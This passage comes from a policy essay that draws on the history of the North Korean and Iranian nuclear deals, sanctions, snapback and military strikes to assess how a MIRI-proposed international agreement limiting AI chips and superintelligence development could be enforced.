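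Miller's finding suggests that such threats could deter most countries. Nearly every government with ambitions in AI buys its chips from American companies and would struggle to replace them. North Korea and Iran, already under heavy sanctions, have little trade left to lose, but they also have few chips and no means of making competitive ones. In the nuclear case, by contrast, isolation made a country harder to punish without preventing it from building a reactor.

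MIRI's post is less convincing when it cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. It says that North Korea left the NPT and met "crippling sanctions from most of the world in response". But the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until almost four years after the withdrawal, and the sanctions on coal, textiles and oil came ten years after that. By then sanctions were useful only as leverage in negotiations. Members of an AI agreement would need chip bans in force before a country tried to train a forbidden model, since chips it had already bought would keep working for years after an embargo.

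Under a second proposal, middle powers, meaning countries too weak to win a race to superintelligence, would form a binding coalition, initially without the superpowers, and press all other countries to join, including the United States and China. The coalition would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

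This plan is attractive because it can start before Washington and Beijing agree. Its members could also have real power over both if they included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, where ASML, TSMC and the main memory companies are based. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands does so through NATO. This kind of dependence is why American threats worked on Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s. Neither government seems likely to cut off American chip companies today to stop an American laboratory. Most of the other members could not afford a long embargo on their largest trading partners, and the United States and China would know that.

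### China as supplier and as member

MIRI assumes that China joins at the start. If China instead stayed outside and sold chips to a holdout, it could veto UN sanctions, as it did in 2022, and members of the agreement would have to act on their own. In 2025 the United States imposed its own sanctions on several small Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, but China remained the main buyer. Sanctions on a patron as large as China also invite retaliation. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which go into electronics, motors and weapons, and it restricted their export in 2025 during its trade dispute with Washington.

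A shortage of chips would limit the damage for a while. China does not yet make enough good AI chips for its own companies, so exporting them would mean giving up chips it needs, whereas buying discounted Iranian oil saves it money. A holdout that depended on Chinese chips probably could not get enough to catch up with the leaders, but it could get enough to break a limit as low as MIRI's. China's chip industry is also growing.

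If China were a member of an AI agreement, no other country could replace it as a supplier of advanced chips, and the Security Council veto would matter much less. But membership would not guarantee enforcement. China voted for all nine resolutions on North Korea, and its trade with the country grew for years afterwards. From 2016, the Council tried to count purchases of North Korean coal with a standard form, but it relied on buyers to report their own purchases. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors from other members would record chips at the factory, so China's customs officers would not be the only check.

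The stronger reason to expect better behaviour from China is that it would be protecting itself. North Korea's warheads are not meant for Beijing, whereas a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten China as much as anyone. Chinese leaders would have to believe this firmly enough to put that threat ahead of whatever else they wanted from the holdout. They thought a nuclear North Korea was bad, but they tolerated it because they thought a collapsed one would be worse.

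The United States has made the same kind of choice. In the 1980s it suspended its sanctions law for Pakistan, which was working on a nuclear bomb, because it needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance to the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It has never imposed sanctions on Israel over its undeclared nuclear weapons. It might also spare an ally that refused to join an AI agreement, or that hosted a data centre the agreement's members were not allowed to see. Other countries could not then impose a chip embargo themselves, because the ally would need chips from Nvidia, an American company.

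## The 1994 and 2015 deals and why they ended

North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 agreed to limit their nuclear programmes in return for benefits. Inspectors confirmed that both countries kept the main limits for several years before the deals collapsed. American critics say that the two countries cheated or were only buying time. North Korean and Iranian officials say that the United States failed to deliver what it promised. Good evidence supports both claims about North Korea, but Iran was complying with its deal when the United States withdrew.

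### The freeze of 1994

The United States and North Korea signed the four-page Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea shut down its one working reactor at Yongbyon, stopped operating the plant that extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, halted construction of two larger reactors, and kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage under IAEA seal. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was complete. Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but the operator has to shut them down to remove the fuel, which inspectors would notice.

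Each side held something back until the other had done its part. As the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains, North Korea had to freeze its plants at once, let inspectors account for all its past plutonium later, and dismantle the old reactors last. The plutonium accounting was due after a significant part of the first new reactor was built but before its key nuclear parts arrived. The United States thereby postponed settling how much plutonium North Korea already had, the question that had caused the crisis. North Korea kept the fuel rods, so it could go back to making plutonium if the new reactors never came.

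The reactors and oil promised to North Korea in the 1994 deal fell behind schedule. In March 1995 the United States, Japan and South Korea set up an organisation called KEDO to provide both, with South Korea and Japan taking on most of the construction cost. President Clinton had made the deal without a Senate vote, and less than three weeks later Republicans won control of Congress, which had to approve money for the oil every year. The oil's annual cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), and some shipments came late. Contractors poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, when the project should have been nearly finished.

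The two governments had also promised to reduce barriers to trade within three months. The United States lifted many of its restrictions in June 2000, more than five years late. George Perkovich, an American nuclear policy scholar, thinks neither side did much to keep this promise (Perkovich, *Why the Iran Nuclear Deal Is Not the North Korea Deal*, 2015). The Iran Watch panel, which included Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator in 1994, suspected a misunderstanding. North Korea probably saw the language about normal relations as a key part of the deal, while the Americans may not have thought it committed them to anything.

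### The enrichment dispute of 2002

North Korea meanwhile began pursuing a different route to the bomb. In 1997 Pakistan gave it centrifuges and design data in exchange for missile technology, according to a CIA report described by the journalist Seymour Hersh and summarised in NDRC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program*. Pervez Musharraf, who later became president of Pakistan, wrote that A. Q. Khan's black-market network had supplied about two dozen centrifuges. North Korea could copy these, but they were far too few to make a bomb.

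The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium plants and did not mention enrichment. But North Korea also promised in the agreement to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment plants. North Korea kept the plutonium freeze, but its secret work on enrichment broke that promise.

American diplomats raised the matter in Pyongyang in October 2002, and KEDO's board voted the next month to stop the oil. By the end of December North Korea had sent the inspectors home and begun restarting its reactor. Bush administration officials admitted that they had not expected such an intense response, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). By April 2003 their policy was to end the framework and refuse bilateral talks until North Korea had satisfied American concerns (Congressional Research Service, 2003). KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December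 2003 and cancelled them in May 2006, saying that North Korea had failed to take the required steps.

North Korea bought the centrifuges more than three years before George W. Bush took office, so his hostility cannot explain the purchase. It may have wanted a fallback because the promised reactors were already behind schedule, or it may never have intended to give up the bomb. The United States was broadly right to suspect an enrichment programme. North Korea acknowledged one in 2009 and showed visitors a plant a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2012). But nobody has shown that North Korea had a plant able to make bomb material in 2002, and by 2007 American intelligence officials had become less confident that it had one.

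The American response is harder to defend. By cutting off the oil over enrichment, the United States gave up its restraint on the plutonium programme, which could produce bombs sooner. In late 2002, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* projected that North Korea would have its first uranium weapons between early 2004 and early 2006, but could start extracting plutonium from the stored rods within weeks of reopening its plant. In 2004, American officials said that North Korea had probably processed most or all of the rods and might have made six to eight bombs from them, according to a later Congressional Research Service briefing.

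### Plutonium that North Korea did not make

In a short paper given to congressional staff in November 2002, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, the CIA estimated that the small reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year. Over the eight years of the freeze, that comes to about 48 kg. This is enough for six bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each, or nine or ten if North Korea needed only 5 kg each, as the 2002 projection assumed.

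The CIA estimated that North Korea's two unfinished reactors would have produced about 275 kg of plutonium a year, enough for 34 bombs at 8 kg each. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded that without the 1994 deal North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003, according to *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. His figure is best read as an upper limit, because North Korea would have had to finish both reactors in the 1990s and run them for about three years, through an economic collapse and a famine.

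North Korea restarted the small reactor in 2003, after the deal ended, but it never completed the two large ones, which had decayed during the freeze. The Agreed Framework therefore permanently prevented most of North Korea's planned plutonium production, even though it failed to keep the country from getting nuclear weapons.

### The terms of the Iran deal

Iran had offered to limit its nuclear program long before 2015. In *Learning from Each Other* (2020), a collection edited by Sharon Squassoni, the retired Russian ambassador Alexander Mariyasov describes Iran's talks with Britain, France and Germany between 2003 and 2005. He says Iran was ready to restrict the number of its centrifuges, cap enrichment at 5% and forgo extracting plutonium if others accepted its right to enrich. According to him, the Europeans were inclined to agree, but the United States refused. Mariyasov is sympathetic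 to Iran, and nobody knows whether it would have kept such a deal. But Iran made the offer before it had an industrial enrichment plant, and by the time the United States negotiated seriously, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges.

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It was about 160 pages long, including annexes. The Security Council endorsed it in a resolution with the full text attached (UN Security Council, *UNSC Res 2231*, 2015), whereas the Agreed Framework was a bilateral agreement that no Council resolution endorsed. The JCPOA also covered both plutonium and uranium.

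The main limits below come from summaries by Senator Manchin's office and the Luxembourg Forum, and from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). The end dates count from January 2016, when the limits took effect.

| Subject | Before the deal | Under the deal | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 2026 |
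| Model used for enrichment | Mostly the old IR-1 | IR-1 only | 2026 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 2031 |
| Highest enrichment level | 20%, until January 2014 | 3.67% | 2031 |
| Enrichment inside the mountain at Fordow | Yes | None | 2031 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore plants | Limited | Continuous | 2041 |
| Seeking nuclear weapons | Banned by the NPT | Banned | None |

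American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. A rough calculation gives similar figures. Making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort. An IR-1 centrifuge does a little under one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need about fourteen months. Starting with the permitted stock of 300 kg would cut that by two or three months. With the earlier stock of 10,000 kg, only about 1,300 units of work remained, which the roughly 10,000 machines then running could have done in under two months. On these figures, removing the stock lengthened breakout time more than removing the centrifuges did.

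Iran acted first, shipping out most of its enriched uranium and dismantling about two thirds of its centrifuges. Once the IAEA had confirmed this in January 2016, the UN and the EU lifted their nuclear sanctions and the United States suspended its own. Iran's oil exports recovered quickly, but large Western banks stayed away for fear of the American sanctions that remained. Iran's national airline ordered 100 Airbus aircraft and received three before the United States revoked the licences.

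Opponents of the 2015 deal attacked its end dates most. Under the agreement, reprinted in USIP's *The Final Deal*, the limits on centrifuge research were to give way to "gradual evolution" after eight years. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that Iran could then start stockpiling advanced centrifuges and have them ready when the ten-year limits ended. Breakout time would have shortened from 2026. Supporters answered that inspections and the ban on weapons would continue, and that any alternative would probably gain less than ten years.

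### The American withdrawal and Iran's breaches

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected to its end dates and to its lack of limits on Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad. The next day the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments, as the agency had reported regularly since early 2016. Iran had slightly exceeded its heavy water allowance twice in 2016 and shipped out the surplus.

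For another year Iran kept to the limits while Britain, France and Germany tried to preserve its trade. They created a payment channel called INSTEX to avoid American sanctions. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

Iran then broke the limits in stages. It exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and abandoned the cap on centrifuges in January 2020. In January 2021 it began enriching to 20%. It ended the additional inspections in February and began enriching to 60% in April, days after sabotage at Natanz. Iran justified these steps by citing a clause that let a participant reduce its own commitments if others were not meeting theirs, and said it would reverse the steps once sanctions relief returned.

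Talks in Vienna to restore the deal began in April 2021 and nearly succeeded in March 2022. Russia, under new sanctions over Ukraine, then demanded guarantees for its trade with Iran. Iran and the United States could not agree on the US listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, or later on the IAEA's inquiry into undeclared uranium. Iran also wanted an assurance that the United States would not leave again under the next president, which President Biden had no power to give. By January 2024 Iran Watch judged the deal unrecoverable, because Iran's advanced centrifuges had made a one-year breakout time nearly impossible to restore. New talks in 2025 stopped when Israel began bombing Iran.

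Critics who say Iran was only buying time have some evidence. Iran had kept an archive of its old weapons research, and it never explained the uranium traces that inspectors found from 2019. Neither fact showed that Iran was breaking the deal's limits before the American withdrawal. No one knows whether Iran would have moved towards a bomb once the limits ended, because the United States left before any of the main ones had expired. In April 2015, three months before the deal was complete, Perkovich argued that Iran had stronger reasons to comply than North Korea had, and that quarrels between Congress and the president could prevent the United States from keeping its side.

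### Snapback

The 2015 deal included a procedure, which diplomats called snapback, for restoring UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments, even if Russia or China objected. Any participant could complain to the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would help restore sanctions rather than block them.

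The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020. Nearly all the other Council members replied that a country that had left the deal could not use the clause. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, after Iran had stopped inspections of its enrichment plants. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before the clause expired.

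The snapback clause worked legally as its drafters intended, but it could not prevent Russia and China from calling its use invalid and refusing to apply the sanctions. It also could be used only against Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, no penalty followed, and Iran's only remedy was to stop complying, which shortened its breakout time and led to the European complaint.

### What each side did with the time

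The Agreed Framework stopped plutonium production for just over eight years. During that time, North Korea obtained centrifuges and, in 1998, tested a long-range missile over Japan. The United States started negotiating limits on North Korea's missiles and was close to an agreement when Clinton's term ended. The two governments did not settle in those eight years how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1994.

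Iran kept to the JCPOA's full limits for three and a half years, or five and a half counting the interim freeze that began in January 2014. The deal let Iran keep testing small numbers of advanced centrifuges, and Iran later used what it had learned to install them in large numbers. France proposed talks on a follow-up agreement in 2018, before the United States withdrew, but nobody negotiated one.

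In both cases the holdout's engineers made more progress in the time available than the diplomats did. Both programmes also grew quickly after the deals ended. North Korea had material for perhaps one or two bombs when the Agreed Framework collapsed, and for several more within about two years. Iran's breakout time fell from a year in 2018 to a week or two in 2024. Later agreements with North Korea achieved less. In February 2012 it promised to suspend tests and enrichment at Yongbyon, but within weeks it announced a satellite launch that ended the arrangement.

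### Promises by governments that change

American presidents made both nuclear deals without a Senate vote, and a successor from the other party abandoned each one. MIRI's draft AI agreement would depend on American politics even more, because its two-member governing council could not work if either the United States or China left.

Congress would find it harder to refuse money for a treaty that the Senate had approved, but Senate approval does not stop a president from leaving. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and neither asked the Senate first. Newell Highsmith, a former State Department lawyer, warns in Squassoni's collection that if American policy keeps changing with domestic politics, other countries may stop treating the United States as "the indispensable party".

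Smaller members of an AI agreement would have to trust both founders. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council can amend the agreement on its own authority after telling the other members why. Members may recommend changes, but the council need not accept them. Chips could include a remote shut-off that the council can use if it cannot verify compliance. These powers help the council keep up with a fast-moving technology. A government that remembered the US withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 might still want some protection against the founders, such as prepaid computing time in a third country that neither founder controlled.

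The draft handles suspected breaches better than the United States did in 2002. A member must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council finds a breach, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of some hardware before anyone considers force. It could therefore respond to a secret project without ending every other limit, whereas the response in 2002 led to the end of the plutonium freeze. However, a finding needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block one against itself or an ally. A rule modeled on snapback would instead suspend chip deliveries to the accused state after a well-documented complaint, unless the council voted to continue them. The United States and China could each abuse that rule against the other's allies, so it would probably need a neutral technical body to certify the complaint.

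### Chips or AI services as payment

The 1994 deal promised North Korea fuel oil and reactors. The oil came by the shipload, and the United States could stop it within weeks. The reactors were the largest part of the reward, but they were useless until finished, so North Korea got nothing usable from them for eight years. AI benefits would arrive sooner. A member of an AI agreement could start using a model over the internet on the day it joined, and new chips would take months or a few years to arrive.

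Chips have a serious drawback as payment because they are the equipment that an AI agreement limits. Paying a state in chips is a little like paying Iran in centrifuges. A state with a large data centre could break out within days of deciding to ignore the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it would need to create superintelligence. They would still keep the chips, because of the good that existing AI can do, and rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement.

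Offering access to AI services is less risky than supplying chips. A customer who asks a foreign model questions cannot train a frontier model on the supplier's machines, and the supplier can end the service at once. But a cautious government would value the service less because the supplier can end it. Other states learned from Iran's experience that the United States may withdraw a benefit even from a country that is complying. Squassoni and Jennifer Knox observe that Iran and North Korea both distrust the United States, match concessions step by step and put off anything irreversible. Such a state would ask for chips it could keep, while the agreement's members would prefer to offer services they could cut off. Chips that run only while several countries renew a licence would be a compromise, if engineers can make the locks secure.

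The draft does not promise delivery either. Sales of chips between members would have a "presumption of approval", but no member would have to sell. The council could also cap world production to prevent stockpiling, which might mean poorer countries get chips last. Inspectors could order a member to switch its chips off whenever their methods could not show what the chips were doing, even if the member had done nothing wrong. The offer would be more dependable if each member had a reserved quota of computing time and compensation for shutdowns that were not its fault.

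### Limits with end dates

Iran might not have accepted permanent limits on enrichment, and an end date can help persuade a reluctant state to join. The agreement can still continue past that date. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

A fixed end date would be riskier in an AI agreement, because training methods could improve while the limits were in force. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. If that rate held through a five-year agreement, a training run of 10^24 FLOP at the end would produce a model as capable as one that took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start (3^5 is 243). A country could end the pause much closer to superintelligence than it began, without breaking any limit on training. Iran's permitted work on advanced centrifuges had a similar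 effect on a smaller scale.

This is the best argument for the research restrictions in MIRI's draft, though they are among its least popular and least verifiable parts. The draft has no end date. MIRI proposes lifting the restrictions when conditions are met, such as a record over several years of solving problems in keeping AI systems under human control. Members would hold a review conference every three years. Without an end date, states would have no fixed date to prepare for, but a government that doubted the danger would see no clear end to its obligations, and the United States and China would decide when the conditions had been met.

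### MIRI's offer of access, tried on the two holdouts

Scher and colleagues think that being able to own and use AI chips without provoking other states would be a positive reason to join an AI agreement. The offer looks weak for North Korea. Perkovich writes that its leaders saw no better option than nuclear weapons for deterring attack, and the Iran Watch panel doubted that economic rewards alone would satisfy a state that wanted weapons for its security. North Korea would have to accept continuous inspection inside any large cluster it used, yet in 1993 it refused to let the IAEA visit two waste sites. It might want AI services to help its hackers steal cryptocurrency, which is a reason for members not to supply those services.

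The offer would suit Iran better. Its leaders wanted trade and technology, and they accepted intrusive inspection to get them. But they also insisted on enriching uranium at home when they could have bought fuel abroad, and Mariyasov describes the nuclear programme as a symbol of independence. Iran might well insist on training its own AI models too. MIRI's draft would partly allow this, since members could train models of up to 10^24 FLOP with approval and monitoring. Perkovich thought that leaving Iran some enrichment gave it a reason to keep the nuclear deal, and permission to train modest models might likewise give it a reason to keep an AI agreement.

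Under the draft, outsiders would also get much of what members get. A non-member could not buy chips, but it could rent them in member countries under monitoring, or use existing AI models over the internet. Scher and colleagues say that members could close both routes. If they did, hospitals and companies in the holdout country would lose services they rely on, and its government would have more reason to build its own. If they left the routes open, a state that needed AI only for ordinary uses could get most of the benefits without admitting inspectors.

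## What sabotage, air strikes and war achieved

Israel has attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States joined it against Iran in June 2025 and again in 2026. The attacks destroyed most of the machinery they targeted. How long they delayed each country's nuclear program is disputed in almost every case. The attacks on Iran also ended the inspections that could have settled the question there.

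### The raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet received its fuel. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs and that attacking it once it was running would have spread radioactive fallout. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council condemned it unanimously.

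Supporters of the raid point out that France never rebuilt the reactor, so Iraq lost its route to plutonium. Critics reply that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made plutonium production hard to hide, and that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein towards a more dangerous programme. The best-documented version of the critics' case is *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer. She found that the weapons effort had drifted before 1981, without firm support from Iraq's leadership. After the raid, Saddam ordered a secret uranium enrichment programme, and in September 1981 he released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of his testimony.

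After almost ten years of this larger effort, Iraq still had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb. The raid may therefore have both made Saddam more determined and delayed him, since his engineers had to start again with a harder technology. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme, so nobody can say when he would have succeeded.

The Syrian raid produced no such reaction. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria's eastern desert that North Korea had helped to build, modelled on its own at Yongbyon. President George W. Bush had declined an Israeli request to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but had found no plant for extracting plutonium, so they had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Syria did not retaliate, and Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, so President Bashar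 al-Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened. He had the ruins levelled and, as far as anyone knows, never tried again. Syria had relied on foreign builders and, unlike Iraq, had few specialists of its own. From 2011 it was also in a civil war.

### Sabotage and killings in Iran

Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. American journalists have reported that the United States and Israel created it together, but neither government has officially confirmed this. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, probably because of the worm, but replaced them within months. Its stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout.

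Gunmen and bombers killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb and soon became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons research before 2003. Within days parliament passed a law that required Iran to enrich uranium to 20% and end the extra inspections unless sanctions were lifted. Iran took both steps in early 2021. It began enriching to 60% that April, after sabotage cut the power at Natanz. Iran had other reasons to build up bargaining power, but the attacks gave supporters of faster enrichment an argument that their opponents found hard to answer.

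### Damage estimates from June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA board found the country non-compliant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* divides the targets into those used to make bomb material and those linked to building a weapon. Satellite images showed varying damage at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, at a centrifuge factory in Karaj, at the Arak reactor and at several research sites. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a truce followed two days later. Iranian authorities counted more than 1,000 dead.

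Israel also killed nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, and named eleven of them. Press reports put the total at almost twenty, and many of the scientists' relatives died with them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*.

President Trump immediately said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Within three days, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported a leaked US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that contradicted him. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collects several later estimates, and the table adds others.

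| Who | When | What they estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked draft | June 2025 | Setback to the programme | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons | Many years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence | June 2025 | Time to rebuild the three main sites | Years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June 2025 | Time until some enrichment could resume | Months |
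| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | Setback to the programme | One to two years |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, American arms-control specialists | 2025 | Time to build one weapon with what was left | One year |
| US intelligence agencies, through unnamed sources | May 2026 | Time to build one weapon | 9–12 months, up from 3–6 |

Some of these figures are compatible. Iran might need years to rebuild Natanz but only months to restart a few centrifuges elsewhere, and making a single bomb requires far less than its old industry. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* draws this distinction and lists the unknowns, chiefly where the uranium enriched to 60% was and how much equipment Iran had moved before the bombing.

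The two Defense Department assessments do conflict, since both describe the setback to the whole programme. The Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years* notes that the analysts had low confidence in the early draft's figure. They had only a couple of days to work on it. The Pentagon's spokesman later said the setback was probably nearer to two years than one. He worked for the government that had ordered the strikes, and the longest estimates generally came from the governments that carried them out.

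The best evidence that the strikes did severe damage is a count of centrifuges. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security concluded from IAEA reports that the strikes had destroyed or disabled every centrifuge installed at the three enrichment plants, and had badly damaged Iran's ability to make new ones and to produce the uranium gas they enrich. In the spring of 2025, Iran's stock of 60% uranium had grown by roughly 40 kg a month, about one bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure. At that rate, Iran would have had material for some sixteen more bombs by October 2026. Halting this production is the strongest argument for the strikes, and it holds as long as Iran has no secret plant in operation.

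The gain was much smaller when measured by the time Iran needed to make one bomb. Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) gives the intelligence agencies' figures for before and after the bombing, which differ by about six months. The 2015 deal had added at least nine months to Iran's breakout time, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because breakout time leaves out the work of building the weapon. But the deal achieved its gain without killing anyone, and it kept inspectors in the plants to confirm it.

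### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met three times in February 2026. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, publicly suggested diluting Iran's 60%-enriched uranium and letting the IAEA back into the bombed sites in exchange for full sanctions relief. Trump wanted no enrichment and limits on missiles, and Iran refused both. After the last round, on 26 February, Oman, which was mediating, said that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and that both sides would send technical teams to Vienna the following Monday. The United States and Israel attacked on Saturday, 28 February, before those talks could take place.

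Trump announced four military aims: to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, to destroy its missiles and its navy, and to weaken the armed groups it supports abroad. He also urged Iranians to overthrow their government. He justified the war partly by saying Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. But on 27 October Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no repair or reconstruction at any damaged site since June 2025. Gabbard had written much the same to Congress earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026).

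Hürriyet Daily News says the attackers hit nuclear sites again. Sources quoted by Reuters in May said the American strikes had concentrated on conventional military targets, Iran's leaders and civilian infrastructure. The individual reports show that both accounts are true.

| Site | What it is | Evidence of a strike in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Main underground enrichment plant, already wrecked | IAEA confirmed damage to entrance buildings, 3 March |
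| Min Zadai | Suspected site for making weapon components | Israel announced the strike, 3 March |
| Taleghan 2, Parchin | Fortified site linked to explosives tests | Satellite analysis |
| Malek Ashtar University, Tehran | Research that Israel ties to weapons | Satellite analysis shows heavy damage |
| A uranium-processing facility | Production of enrichment feedstock | Israeli strike in late March |
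| Darkhovin | Unfinished power plant | Iran's claim, July |

Reuters' *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant were bombed* (2026) is the source for the damage at Natanz, and adds that the agency detected no further harm to the plant itself. The satellite analysis is again by the Institute for Science and International Security. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary (2026), Israel and the United States did little new damage to the enrichment plants and instead targeted at least seven sites connected with turning uranium into a weapon. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, lists Taleghan 2 and Pickaxe Mountain as the two important sites that neither country had attacked in June 2025. Pickaxe Mountain is a tunnel complex near Natanz that Iran may have intended for centrifuge work or for storing uranium.

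The institute thinks losing these sites has significantly lengthened the time Iran would need to finish a weapon. US intelligence agencies disagreed, at least as of early May, when their estimate was still nine months to a year, as it had been the summer before. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of the programme, told Reuters this was unsurprising because, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. David Albright, the institute's head and a former inspector, put more weight on the deaths of scientists. He said bombing can destroy know-how, though not knowledge, and he now doubts that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

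Fighting largely stopped with a truce on 7 April. Pakistan mediated a memorandum in June, but the United States then resumed its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). In July Iran asked the IAEA to condemn a strike on Darkhovin (Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026)). By mid-November Trump was saying that the war was in effect over "militarily", and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saw no need for more military action because economic pressure on Iran was so great (JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*).

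### The uranium that nobody can account for

The IAEA has not verified Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% uranium since the days before the bombing. Infobae reports that in March 2026 the agency estimated that a little more than 200 kg was still at Isfahan and that some was at Natanz. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved, but he could not confirm it (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). CSIS's *Trump May Seize Iran’s Nuclear Stockpile* says the uranium is in several clandestine facilities, which inspectors have not confirmed either.

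The newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan makes this worse. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that diplomats suspect the plant is in the same tunnel network where Iran stored 60% uranium, and that satellites have recorded vehicles near the entrances. If so, Iran may have both the uranium and a place to enrich it where bombs cannot reach. This uranium needs so little further enrichment that a plant far smaller than Natanz or Fordow could bring it to weapons grade. The lack of repairs at the damaged sites is good news, but it is not evidence about a site whose location outsiders do not know.

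In the spring of 2026, American officials considered sending ground troops to seize the uranium at Isfahan, but they had not sent them by mid-November. Air strikes can bury the uranium or block access to it, but removing it requires either soldiers in the tunnels or Iran's consent.

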